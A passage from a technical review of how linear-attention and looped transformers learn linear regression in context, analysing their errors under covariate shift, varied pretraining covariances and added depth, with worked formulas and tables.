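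Garg and colleagues anticipated part of this when choosing their baselines, noting that averaging the y_i x_i requires no inverse and so might be easier for a model to encode than least squares. Other work has tried to build in the inverse directly. With a single input variable, the inverse is just division by one number. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer with linear attention that outputs the least-squares estimate, using layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, to do the division. Trained models of the same size didn't necessarily use this construction, since in one training run the division may not have gone through layer normalisation. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives a construction for the same problem with masked linear attention,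 in which a token can use only the tokens before it. Both papers are about what weights can represent in the one-variable case, where the input has only one direction, so a model can't confuse directions.

### How far one number per prompt can go

When the inputs are rescaled by c, dividing the prediction by c² is enough to correct it, which is much simpler than applying a full inverse. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) studies a correction of this type using the attention temperature, a number that divides the attention scores before the softmax. For a simplified, mathematically tractable softmax, the paper derives the temperature that minimises the test error. If pretraining inputs have covariance I and test inputs have covariance aI, this temperature approaches a as the prompt grows. In a linear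 layer, the temperature divides the prediction, so setting it to a = c² cancels the error exactly in the limit of long prompts.

A single temperature can't fully correct for the swapped axes. If the layer's preconditioner is Λ⁻¹ = diag(1/4, 1), the two axes need divisors of 1/4 and 4. The best single divisor for this test distribution is about 3.9, which lowers the expected error from 36.6 to 0.88, or 0.18 after normalisation. But the layer then recovers only 6% of the first coordinate of w, because that axis needs a divisor of 1/4. The temperature also has to be chosen for the test distribution, which requires estimating the shift first.

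Demir and Doğan call mean shift a critical failure mode of linear attention. Their simplified softmax subtracts the prompt's means, which makes the model insensitive to a changed input mean but does not correct for rescaled inputs or swapped variances. As in linear attention, their model has a matrix fitted to the pretraining covariance, which causes errors when the covariance changes.

### Short pretraining prompts can hide the failure

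The three calculations assumed very long pretraining prompts. For a finite pretraining prompt length N, we replace Λ⁻¹ with Γ⁻¹ in the error formula. On long test prompts, the layer is then exact when the test covariance Λ' equals Γ, which is larger than the pretraining covariance Λ. Because the layer is not exact when Λ' equals Λ, some covariate shifts reduce the error.

With Λ = I, the preconditioner is αI, where α = 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N). If the test inputs are c times as large as in pretraining, the normalised error is

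```
(1 − αc²)² + α²c⁴ (d + 1)/M
```

The table gives this error for d = 20:

| Scale of test inputs (c) | N and M very large | N = 40, M very large | N = M = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.344 |
| 1.235 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1.414 | 1 | 0.097 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 24 | 42 |

After pretraining with N = 40, the layer shrinks its estimate by a factor of 0.656. Making the inputs 1.235 times as large multiplies the estimate by 1.525, which cancels the shrinkage. On long test prompts, scaling the inputs by any c between 1 and about 1.43 gives a lower error than no shift. Someone who tested only mild enlargements with long prompts could conclude that the layer tolerates covariate shift, or even benefits from it.

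The improvement depends on the length of the test prompt. The best scale satisfies c² = (1 + (d + 1)/N) / (1 + (d + 1)/M), so it is 1 when M = N, larger for longer test prompts and smaller for shorter ones. When M = N, the error is 1 − αc²(2 − c²), which exceeds 1 when c² > 2, the same threshold as for infinitely long prompts.

Shrinkage also reduces the other failures but doesn't remove them. For the swapped axes with N = 40 and a very long test prompt, it lowers the error from 36.6 to about 25, which is still five times the error of predicting zero.

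### Does matching OLS show that a model runs OLS?

Researchers often infer a model's procedure from its predictions, but a trained transformer can predict almost the same values as OLS on prompts like those in pretraining without having learned OLS. With Λ = I, d = 20 and N = M = 1,000, the linear layer's normalised error is 0.021, so its predictions are close to those of OLS. On inputs twice as large, its error is 8.8, while that of OLS is still zero. Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the rescaling example that the layer's algorithm differs from OLS, although its predictions may look similar in some settings.

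Long prompts from the pretraining distribution all have nearly the same sample covariance S, so a procedure that inverts S and one that stores Λ⁻¹ in its weights give almost the same answers on them. Accurate predictions on these prompts therefore don't show which procedure the model learned, and finding out requires prompts with a different S.

Short prompts are more informative, even without any shift. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, no fixed preconditioner achieves an error below 0.344. Garg and colleagues measured a far lower error at this length, so their transformer must have adapted its computation to the S of each prompt. This doesn't show that it can invert every S. The eigenvalues of S in such prompts mostly lie between about 0.1 and 3, and several attention layers together can approximate the inverse well in this range. A model that does so would match OLS in distribution but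 could fail once the inputs are three times as large.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on noiseless prompts whose 20-dimensional inputs all lay in one randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the models on new prompts from that subspace, from the 10-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it, and from the full space. OLS can solve all of these once a prompt has enough examples. The transformers did well in the training subspace and much worse in the orthogonal one. When test inputs blended the two subspaces, the error rose gradually as the orthogonal component grew.

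Hill and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned OLS but applied it only within the training subspace, which would be one defence of the OLS explanation. They projected the blended prompts onto that subspace and ran OLS on the result. The transformer's errors differed from this baseline's, so that simple version of the defence doesn't fit.

They also found that on familiar prompts, all methods had similar errors with fewer than 20 examples, but with more, the error of OLS was several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. This suggests that the transformer uses a different procedure from OLS, but it is weaker evidence than the subspace test, because a network that carried out OLS imprecisely would also have a floor on its error.

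The subspace test is demanding because it evaluates the model in directions that pretraining never contained. If all pretraining inputs to a single linear layer lie in a subspace, the loss depends only on how A acts within it, so training provides no information about the rest of A. On the orthogonal subspace, the layer therefore still applies its initial weights. OLS avoids this problem because it has no pretrained weights. Hill and colleagues' transformer is much more complex than this layer, but the result is consistent with a model that stores part of the required information in its weights instead of computing it from the prompt.

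The match can break without any change in the inputs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts of 20 examples in five dimensions, then changed the distribution of the regression targets but not the spectrum of the inputs. The transformer generalised poorly, while gradient descent was much less affected. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered prompts to force a chosen wrong prediction from a transformer. These prompts often failed to force that prediction from OLS, or even from another large transformer that differed only in its random seed, although the two transformers were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts.

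## Does pretraining on many covariances repair a single layer?

A single linear attention layer fails on a new covariance because pretraining fits its preconditioner to one covariance. Drawing a new covariance Λ for every pretraining prompt doesn't fix this, although the layer handles task vectors that change from prompt to prompt. Even when the test covariance comes from the same distribution as the pretraining covariances, the layer makes large errors that longer prompts don't remove.

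### The matrix that training finds

Theorem 4.5 of Zhang and colleagues covers this case under some restrictions. Every Λ is diagonal, so an input's coordinates are uncorrelated and only their variances change between prompts. The diagonal entries are independent and strictly positive, have finite third moments, and may follow different distributions. The examples and query in a prompt share the same Λ. As before, the task vectors are standard Gaussian, the labels have no noise, and the supply of prompts is unlimited.

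From a suitable small starting point, gradient flow again converges to a global minimum of the loss, with the weights p and q at zero. The preconditioner is now

```
A = E[Λ²] (E[Γ Λ²])⁻¹ ,    with  Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I
```

where the averages are over the pretraining distribution of Λ. If Λ never varies, this reduces to Γ⁻¹, the earlier result.

With long prompts the formula is easy to derive, because each coordinate can be treated separately. Suppose a coordinate has variance λ in some prompt, and the matching diagonal entry of A is a. The layer then recovers the fraction aλ of that coordinate of w, and the expected squared error from this coordinate is λ(1 − aλ)². Averaging over prompts gives

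```
E[λ(1 − aλ)²] = E[λ] − 2a E[λ²] + a² E[λ³] ,   lowest at  a = E[λ²] / E[λ³]
```

The layer gets this coordinate right only if a equals 1/λ, but a is a fixed weight and λ changes between prompts, so training settles on a compromise. If the variance is 1 in half of the prompts and 4 in the other half, the right value of a is 1 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. Training gives a = 17/65, or about 0.26, which is nearly right for the prompts with variance 4 but recovers only 26% of the coordinate in the others. Large variances dominate the compromise because overshooting there increases the loss sharply.

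### The exponential example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the failure with variances that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then E[λ²] = 2 and E[λ³] = 6, so A = I/3 for long prompts. In a test prompt with covariance Λ_new, the layer predicts x_queryᵀ Λ_new w / 3. For a fixed query and w, the average prediction over Λ_new is one third of the correct answer, because the mean of Λ_new is the identity.

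A prediction that is too small by a constant factor would be easy to repair, since we could multiply the output by 3. But that would make A the identity and raise the normalised error to E[λ(1 − λ)²] = 3, three times the error of always predicting zero. The real problem is that the right factor varies, between prompts and between the coordinates of one prompt. With A = I/3 the normalised error is

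```
E[λ(1 − λ/3)²] = 1 − 4/3 + 6/9 = 1/3
```

and no other A does better on this distribution. The table shows how the layer treats a coordinate, depending on its variance in the test prompt.

| Variance λ of the coordinate | Fraction of that coordinate of w recovered | Normalised error in that coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
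| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 |

The recovered fraction is proportional to λ and is correct only at λ = 3. About 95% of the variances in this distribution are below 3, so the layer usually undershoots. It overshoots on the remaining 5%, which account for a fifth of the total error. About one draw in 400 has λ above 6, where the layer does worse than predicting zero.

On the small prompt from the first section, a layer with A = I/3 uses (1.33, 0.33) in place of w = (2, 1), so it predicts 2 for the query instead of 4.

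Short pretraining prompts add the shrinkage described earlier. For d = 20 and N = 40, Theorem 4.5 gives A = 0.276 I, and the normalised error is 0.448 on test prompts of 40 examples and 0.353 on very long ones. Lengthening both the pretraining and test prompts reduces the error to 1/3 at best, whereas with a fixed covariance it would reduce the error to zero.

### What the variety buys

Varied pretraining still greatly changes the layer's behaviour. The next table compares the layer pretrained on exponential variances with one pretrained only on identity covariance, for very long prompts. OLS has zero error in every row.

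| Test covariance | Normalised error, pretrained on identity | Normalised error, pretrained on exponential variances |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0.44 |
| Exponential variances | 3 | 0.33 |
| Exponential variances, all multiplied by 4 | 81 | 6.3 |

Pretraining on many covariances gives the layer a much lower error on unfamiliar covariances, but a large error on the identity covariance, which the other layer handles perfectly. The improvement comes from a smaller preconditioner, which overshoots less often. The layer still has no way to adapt to the covariance, and its error in the last row is still much worse than predicting zero.

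### How much variation is too much?

Substituting the best a into the error and dividing by E[λ], the error of predicting zero, gives a general formula for one coordinate with long prompts:

```
normalised error = 1 − E[λ²]² / ( E[λ] E[λ³] )
```

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[λ²]² is at most E[λ] E[λ³], with equality only if λ is constant, so any variation in λ leaves some error. The layer is still exact on a coordinate whose variance never changes, even if the others vary, because each coordinate has its own entry in A.

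The error is small when the variances differ only slightly. For variances spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, it is 0.0033, which would be hard to notice in an experiment. Log-normal variances, whose logarithms are Gaussian with standard deviation s, make spreads easy to compare because the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−s²). In this table the median variance is 1.

| s | Range that holds 95% of the variances | Variance at which the layer is correct | Normalised error |
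|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.14 to 7.1 | 12.2 | 0.63 |

With s = 1 the layer is correct only for a variance that hardly ever occurs, since rare large values dominate E[λ³].

A wider spread of variances doesn't always mean a larger normalised error, though. If the variance is 1 or 100 with equal probability, the formula gives an error of only 0.01, compared with 0.11 when the two values are 1 and 4. The layer fits the variance of 100 almost perfectly but recovers only 1% of the coordinate when the variance is 1. This failure barely affects the average because labels in low-variance prompts are small and contribute little to the squared error. An experiment should therefore report the error separately for each kind of prompt, since the average can be low even when the layer fails almost completely on half of them.

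### Optimisation failure or expressive limit?

A trained model can perform badly because training stopped at poor weights, or because its architecture has no good weights. A better optimiser, a different initialisation or a longer run might fix the first problem, but the second requires a different architecture or an easier task.

Theorem 4.5 rules out the first explanation here because gradient flow reaches a global minimum. The remaining error of 1/3 is therefore the lowest that any weights of this layer can achieve on the exponential distribution with long prompts. The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of pretraining covariances, so a shortage of data isn't the cause either.

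The layer's expressive limit doesn't depend on how it is trained. Nonzero weights p and q don't help, because they either change the effective A or add terms that don't depend on the sign of w, and on average those terms can only add error. The best the layer can do is therefore a fixed A. With long prompts, an exact prediction requires AΛ = I for every Λ that occurs, so A would have to equal Λ⁻¹ for each one, which is impossible for two different covariances.

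*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi et al., 2024) proves a lower bound of this kind for linear attention with arbitrary weights. In any noiseless regression problem, multiplying the example inputs and their labels by a common factor c, while leaving the query alone, does not change the correct answer. For one layer, however, some c between 1 and 2 makes the prediction wrong by at least a quarter of the correct answer. The cause is the factor of c² from the previous section, which no weights can cancel.

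Theorem 4.5 is about the average error. The worst-case error can be calculated exactly for long prompts with covariance λI, where λ can be anywhere between α and β. The prediction for a given query and task vector is proportional to λ, so for any A, the relative error is at least (β − α)/(β + α) at one end of this range. If λ can vary by a factor of 4, this lower bound is 60%. Changing the pretraining distribution can move error from one covariance to another, but it can't reduce the worst-case error below this bound.

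*In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) bounds the error of a one-layer linear transformer pretrained on a single covariance. Under covariate shift the bound doesn't go to zero as the amount of data grows, which is consistent with the exact formulas above.

### Covariances that are not diagonal

Diagonal covariances all have the same eigenvectors, the coordinate axes. Using only diagonal covariances leaves out prompts in which coordinates are correlated and the correlations change, so that the directions of high and low variance differ from prompt to prompt. It also makes the task somewhat easier, because the layer can store a separate number for each axis when the axes are the same in every prompt.

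The argument that no fixed A can equal two different inverses never used the diagonal assumption, so the expressive limit holds in general. The assumption matters for the formula. Without it, the A that minimises the loss solves

```
E[Λ A Γ Λ] = E[Λ²]
```

This is a system of d² linear equations for the entries of A, with a unique solution when every Λ is positive definite. When Λ is diagonal, the equations separate, and Theorem 4.5 gives the solution. This step doesn't require the diagonal entries to be independent. In general, A doesn't commute with Λ and the solution has no such simple form, but we can compute it numerically.

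The equations also simplify at the opposite extreme, where the directions are completely random. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, study prompts whose covariances all have the same eigenvalues but a random rotation each, drawn uniformly from all rotations. No direction is special in this distribution, and they prove that gradient flow on the preconditioner, starting from zero, keeps it a multiple of the identity. They point out that a single layer then can't reach zero loss, even with infinitely long prompts. Setting the depth to one in their training equation, with isotropic task vectors, gives

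```
A = a I ,    a = tr(Λ²) / tr(Λ³)
```

This is the same compromise as in the diagonal case, except that the averages are over the eigenvalues of one covariance instead of over prompts. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, a is again 17/65. The layer recovers 105% of w along the high-variance direction and 26% along the other. The normalised error is 0.11 for every rotation, compared with 7.3 for the swapped axes in the previous section.

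For random rotations, varied pretraining therefore prevents the worst failures without curing the problem. How much error remains depends on the eigenvalues. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, derive the loss of linear attention under the same rotations and allow the task vectors to have their own variances. For one layer and long prompts, their formula reduces to

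```
loss = Σ λ_k ω_k (1 − a λ_k)²
```

where λ_k is the input variance along the k-th eigenvector and ω_k is the variance of the task vector along it. Suppose the task vectors are isotropic, so that every ω_k is 1, and the input variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/20. The best a is then about 1.33 and the normalised error is 0.41. The layer recovers 133% of w along the first direction, 66% along the second and 7% along the last. One step size can't serve all 20 directions, but several steps can come closer, and both papers find that the error falls when they add layers.

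Neither theorem covers the cases in between, such as covariances whose directions vary only a little around a typical orientation. The linear equations for A still apply there, and no single layer can be exact, but the two theorems don't prove that gradient flow on v and B always reaches the solution. Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models, whose architecture is more widely used, on random diagonal covariances, and these did better than the single layer.

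## Do more layers or shared weights restore robustness?

Adding layers lets a linear transformer correct much of the error that a single layer makes on a new covariance, but only if that covariance is within a certain range. Outside the range, each extra layer makes the error larger. The range depends on the pretraining covariances and on whether the layers share their weights, as they do in a looped transformer, which applies the same layer several times.

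### What a stack of linear layers computes

A single layer takes one preconditioned gradient step from w = 0. To take a second step, the next layer needs the part of each label that the first step left unexplained. The label slots of the tokens can carry this information. Each layer replaces an example's label with y_i − w_ℓ·x_i, where w_ℓ is the estimate after ℓ layers, and leaves the inputs x_i alone. The same update, applied to the query's slot, builds up the prediction with a minus sign, which the model removes at the end. The estimate then follows

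```
w_(ℓ+1) = w_ℓ + A_(ℓ+1) (1/M) Σ (y_i − w_ℓ·x_i) x_i
```

In the small prompt from the first section, w = (2, 1) and S = diag(2, 1). If the first layer has preconditioner I/2, its estimate of w is (2, 0.5), so it predicts 3 for the query. The layer also subtracts its predictions from the labels, leaving residuals of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each residual by its input and averaging the results gives (0, 0.5). A second layer with preconditioner I adds this to the estimate, which gives (2, 1) and the correct prediction of 4.

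The same two layers also solve any prompt in which S has eigenvalues 1 and 2, whatever its eigenvectors, including S = diag(1, 2). A single layer with preconditioner diag(1/2, 1) solves only the original case, S = diag(2, 1).

For noiseless labels, the part of w that remains unexplained after L layers is

```
w − w_L = (I − A_L S) ··· (I − A_1 S) w
```

Suppose that each preconditioner is a multiple of the identity, a_ℓ I. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the fraction of w still missing is then

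```
r(λ) = (1 − a_1 λ)(1 − a_2 λ) ··· (1 − a_L λ)
```

This residual r(λ) is a polynomial of degree L in λ that equals 1 at λ = 0. OLS has r(λ) = 0 for every positive λ, which no such polynomial can match. A stack can at best keep r small over some interval of eigenvalues. Far beyond the interval, r grows like λ^L.

### How many layers does a range of covariances need?

Suppose the eigenvalues of S can lie between 1 and 9. The step size that minimizes the worst-case residual for one layer is 0.2, which leaves a residual of 0.8 at λ = 1 and −0.8 at λ = 9. So along an eigenvector of S, the layer's estimate of w can be anywhere from 20% to 180% of the correct value, depending on the prompt.

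With more layers, the best step sizes come from the Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on an interval and grow as fast as possible outside it. Stretching one to fit the interval from 1 to 9 and dividing by its value at zero gives the smallest worst-case residual possible for a polynomial of that degree. For two layers, the steps are 0.128 and 0.460. At λ = 9, the larger step multiplies the error by −3.1 and the smaller one by −0.15, so together they reduce it to 0.47 of its original size.

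The next table compares these steps with equal steps of 0.2. It also includes λ = 18, which occurs when inputs are 41% larger than the largest the steps allow for.

| Layers | Worst residual for λ in [1, 9], Chebyshev steps | Worst residual for λ in [1, 9], equal steps | Residual at λ = 18, Chebyshev steps | Residual at λ = 18, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
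| 4 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 101 | 46 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.17 | 10,200 | 2,100 |

Unequal steps are much more efficient inside the range, but they fail faster outside it. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, each further Chebyshev step multiplies the residual by about (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), compared with (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for an equal step. Here those factors are 0.5 and 0.8.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that layers that update only the label slots need a depth of order √κ, whatever their weights. The proof uses the rescaling from the previous section, which multiplies the example inputs and labels by c but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Each layer raises the prediction's degree in c by at most two, so after L layers the prediction is a polynomial in c of degree at most 2L that vanishes at c = 0. Such a polynomial can't stay close to a constant over a long range of c, and Gatmiry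 and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that some c between 1 and 36L² makes the prediction wrong by at least a quarter of the correct answer. The bad values of c fill an interval whose length doesn't shrink as the model gets deeper. The lemma also covers attention that sets negative scores to zero, because the remaining scores still grow in proportion to the inputs.

With Chebyshev steps, √κ layers are also enough, up to a factor that depends on the required accuracy. But these steps need different weights in every layer. A looped model of this type has to use equal steps, and Gatmiry and colleagues' construction for it needs a number of loops proportional to κ.

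A layer that may also rewrite the input slots can raise the degree much faster. It multiplies three copies of the token matrix, so the degree can triple with each layer, and the lower bound falls to order log κ. Newton's method for inverting a matrix reaches this order. It keeps an estimate M_j of S⁻¹ and updates it by

```
M_(j+1) = 2 M_j − M_j S M_j ,      so that   I − M_(j+1) S = (I − M_j S)²
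```

Each step squares the residual, so if 90% of a component of w is missing at the start, successive steps leave 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% missing. Gatmiry and colleagues cite a construction by Fu and colleagues (2023) that runs this method with the same weights in every loop, plus eight extra layers. Sharing weights therefore does not increase the order of the depth here.

The table converts these rates into the number of steps needed to bring the worst-case residual down to 0.1. The Newton column assumes that M_0 is a well-chosen multiple of S, as in the construction, and leaves out the eight extra layers.

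| Ratio κ of largest to smallest eigenvalue | Equal steps | Chebyshev steps | Newton steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 | 116 | 15 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 11,513 | 150 | 27 |

Newton's method saves layers only when κ is large, and it can diverge when it starts outside its convergence range. For example, a residual of −1.5 grows to 2.25, 5.1 and 26 over three steps.

All of these constructions show what suitable weights could do. Whether training finds them depends on the pretraining data.

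### A fixed pretraining covariance leaves a deep model brittle

Bordelon and colleagues study looped linear attention, so each of the L steps uses the same preconditioner. With a fixed pretraining covariance Λ and very long prompts, one layer is already exact, so more layers bring no improvement, and the deep model also ends up with Λ⁻¹ in every step. On long test prompts with covariance Λ', the matrix I − Λ⁻¹Λ' therefore acts on w L times. For standard Gaussian task vectors and queries with covariance Λ', the expected error is

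```
E(ŷ − y_query)² = tr[ ((I − Λ⁻¹Λ')^L)ᵀ Λ' (I − Λ⁻¹Λ')^L ]
```

With L = 1, this is the formula for the one-layer failure. If the test inputs are c times as large as in pretraining, the normalised error becomes (c² − 1)^(2L):

| Scale of test inputs (c) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 1.414 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
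| 2 | 9 | 81 | 6,561 |

More layers help when c² is below 2 but hurt when it is above 2. When the inputs are small, each step undershoots, and later steps can make up the difference. When the inputs are too large, each step overshoots by more than the error it was correcting.

The error also grows with depth for the swapped axes from the one-layer calculations, where Λ = diag(4, 1) and Λ' = diag(1, 4). It rises from 36.6 with one layer to 324 with two and about 26,000 with four, compared with 5 for always predicting zero. Nearly all of the error comes from the axis whose variance rose. Bordelon and colleagues tested a gentler change by rotating the pretraining covariance by increasing angles while keeping its eigenvalues fixed. The loss increased with the angle at every depth they tried.

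With shorter pretraining prompts, depth does help, even when Λ never changes, because each prompt's S differs from Λ and several steps can adapt to it. Bordelon and colleagues work this out for isotropic inputs in the limit where N and d grow in proportion. Training sets the step size to the best value for L steps of gradient descent. For one layer, minimising the loss formula in their preprint gives 1/(1 + N/d). This equals 0.67 for N = d/2 and 0.33 for N = 2d, close to the 0.344 computed earlier for d = 20 and N = 40. The preprint instead gives the one-layer loss as (1 + N/d)^(−2), which can't be right. It equals 0.44 for N = d/2, but such prompts leave half of w undetermined, so no method can get below 0.5. With two layers, the preprint's loss formula gives 0.185 for N = 2d, and with unlimited depth the loss goes to zero whenever N is at least d.

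Pretraining on short prompts therefore exposes a deep model to many different S, and the model approaches the very brittle solution in the table above as the training prompts get longer. But a model pretrained on short prompts still has limited tolerance to covariance changes. In the two-layer case with N = 2d, the best step is 2/3, so on long test prompts the model does worse than predicting zero once c² exceeds 3.

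### Varied pretraining makes depth useful

With the randomly rotated covariances from the previous section, training keeps the preconditioner a multiple of the identity at every depth. The model therefore learns plain gradient descent, which doesn't favour any direction. A deeper model takes more steps.

For eigenvalues 4 and 1, one layer has a normalised error of 0.11, as calculated earlier. Two equal steps of the best size, 0.318, reduce it to 0.048, and four equal steps reduce it to 0.007. These errors are the same for every rotation of the covariance, including the swapped axes, where the model with a fixed preconditioner did badly.

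Adding layers reduces the error more slowly when the eigenvalues fall off gradually over many directions. With L steps of size about 1/λ_1, where λ_1 is the largest eigenvalue, the model fits only directions whose variance is above roughly λ_1/L. Bordelon and colleagues assume that the k-th eigenvalue falls off as k^(−ν), and that the label variance from directions beyond the k-th falls off as k^(−νβ). The loss then falls with depth as L^(−β). For example, if the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² and the task vectors are isotropic, β is 1/2, and halving the error takes four times as many layers.

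This model is robust to rotation but only partly robust to other changes. A step of size a shrinks the error along a direction only if the eigenvalue λ for that direction is below 2/a. For the two-layer model, the step is 0.318, so the limit is 6.3, and the largest eigenvalue in pretraining is 4. Making the inputs more than about 25% larger than in pretraining therefore causes the error along the high-variance direction to grow from layer to layer. Extra loops can't raise the limit, because it depends only on the step size.

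Two layers with separate step sizes of 1/4 and 1 would solve the same pretraining distribution exactly, since the step of 1/4 removes the error at λ = 4 and the step of 1 removes it at λ = 1. Training doesn't necessarily reach these step sizes. Bordelon and colleagues also analysed layers with separate weights, and on this distribution gradient flow keeps the layers equal if they start equal, for example at zero. The model then behaves like a looped one and never reaches the better solution.

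Taking two equal steps may be an advantage. At λ = 2.5, halfway between the two pretraining eigenvalues, they miss w by only 4%, while the separate steps overshoot it by 56%.

### Separate layers can fit the pretraining covariances too closely

Theorem 6 of Gatmiry and colleagues considers pretraining covariances with eigenvalues between α and β, where β is at least ten times α. For some pretraining distributions in this range, a model with separate layers reaches a pretraining loss of exactly zero, the global minimum, but fails on other covariances in the same range. If the test distribution gives probability ε to covariances with eigenvalues between 8α and just below β, the test loss is at least proportional to ε·9^(L−1).

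For example, suppose that pretraining uses only the covariances I, 1.5 I, 2 I and 10 I, equally often, with very long prompts. Four layers with steps 1, 1/1.5, 1/2 and 1/10 make no error on any of them. A looped model has to use the same step in every layer. The step that minimises its average normalised error is about 0.167, which leaves an average error of 0.10.

| Covariance of test inputs | Occurs in pretraining | Normalised error, four separate layers | Normalised error, one layer looped four times |
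|---|---|---|---|
| I | yes | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 I | yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 I | yes | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 I | no | 49 | below 0.0001 |
| 8 I | no | 331 | 0.0002 |
| 10 I | yes | 0 | 0.04 |
| 20 I | no | 4.4 million | 890 |

Three of the separate layers have large steps because they were fitted to small variances. At a variance of 8, each of the three multiplies the error by at least 3, and only the last layer reduces it. The error grows exponentially as more such layers are added, so a tiny amount of test probability in the gap between the pretraining covariances can cause a large average error. Gatmiry and colleagues report that the change in the test distribution needed to cause a large error falls roughly as 9^(−L) for L layers. They measure the change by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

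The theorem shows that a bad global minimum exists for some pretraining distributions, but not that training usually ends there. The example allows a perfect fit because it has no more distinct variances than layers. If pretraining covered the whole interval from α to β, the residual polynomial could not vanish at every variance, so the best layers with separate weights would have to keep it small throughout the interval, much as Chebyshev steps do.

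Looped models, by contrast, have a guarantee. Theorem 7 of Gatmiry and colleagues requires that, in every direction, the inputs have a variance close to β in at least some fixed fraction of the pretraining prompts. They call such a distribution right-spread-out. Under this condition, the best shared preconditioner also works on any other distribution of covariances whose eigenvalues lie between α and slightly below β.

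Because the weights are shared, the model repeats the same step L times. A step of 1/β never overshoots on the pretraining range, so its loss is bounded. A step well above 2/β would overshoot on prompts with variance near β, and repeating it L times would greatly amplify the error. The best step must therefore be at most about 2/β, and a step of that size reduces the error for every variance below β.

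The guarantee also needs many loops. The printed theorem bounds the test loss by the smaller of a chosen tolerance ε' and (1 − α/β)^(2L), but its proof supports only the larger of ε' and d(1 − α/β)^L. For d = 20 and β = 9α, it takes about 65 loops to bring d(1 − α/β)^L below 0.01. The width of the excluded strip below β also shrinks only as 1/L. With four loops, as in the table above, the theorem guarantees very little, even though the looped model does well in that example.

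The experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues agree with the theory but are fairly narrow. They trained restricted linear attention on ten-dimensional prompts with 20 examples, and every covariance was a multiple of the identity. When they drew variances uniformly between 1 and κ, for κ = 2, 4 and 8, models needed more layers as κ grew, and a looped model needed about as many loops as an ordinary model needed layers. They then pretrained on 2, 5 or 9 evenly spaced variances between 1 and 8, and tested on variances up to 0.5 away from those values. The looped model was more robust in all three cases, and the gap was largest with two pretraining variances. With more pretraining variances, the looped model became almost insensitive to the change in variance.

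Those tests used only variances close to the pretraining variances, and they didn't change the relative variances of different directions. They support the claim that looped models interpolate better between pretraining covariances, but they don't show whether looped models cope with larger inputs.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that a model's loss can fall with every added layer, whatever the covariance, only if all its layers have the same preconditioner, as in a looped model. For a given covariance, a looped model's loss eventually changes in only one direction as loops are added, so the effect of more loops is predictable. The label slots, which hold the part of each example's label that the model has not yet fitted, can also warn of failure. If these residuals shrink to zero on a prompt whose examples span the input space, the query's error does too. If they grow, the prompt's covariance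 is outside the range in which the steps converge.

### Why did looped transformers do worse on enlarged inputs?

In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested looping on a GPT-2 architecture with softmax attention and MLP blocks. They compared the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues with a single layer of the same kind run 20 times, which has a twelfth of the parameters. They added the original prompt back to the layer's input in each loop. Without this step, the model's error grew quickly when they ran more loops than in training.

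The looped model and the 12-layer transformer were both pretrained only on standard Gaussian inputs, with 20 dimensions and 40 examples per prompt. On prompts like these, the looped model matched the 12-layer transformer and came close to OLS. When the inputs had a skewed covariance, with variances that differed between directions, the looped model did better than the 12-layer transformer and matched or beat ordinary transformers with up to 20 layers. But when the inputs were twice as large as in pretraining, it did only about as well as an ordinary transformer with four layers, and when they were three times as large, it did worse than the 12-layer transformer.

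Theorem 7 covers only test variances below the largest one that pretraining supplied in every direction, so the scaling result does not contradict it. Tripling the inputs multiplies every eigenvalue of S by 9. The eigenvalues were mostly below 3 in pretraining but reach about 26 after scaling. A linear loop that converges on the original range would diverge at these larger eigenvalues.

The skewed covariance is a less clear case. Lower variance in some directions does little harm to a looped model because it only slows convergence there. Higher variance is harmful if it exceeds the pretraining range, so whether the theorem applies depends on the largest variance in the test inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' results as agreeing with their own, which is fair for skewed inputs but not for enlarged ones.

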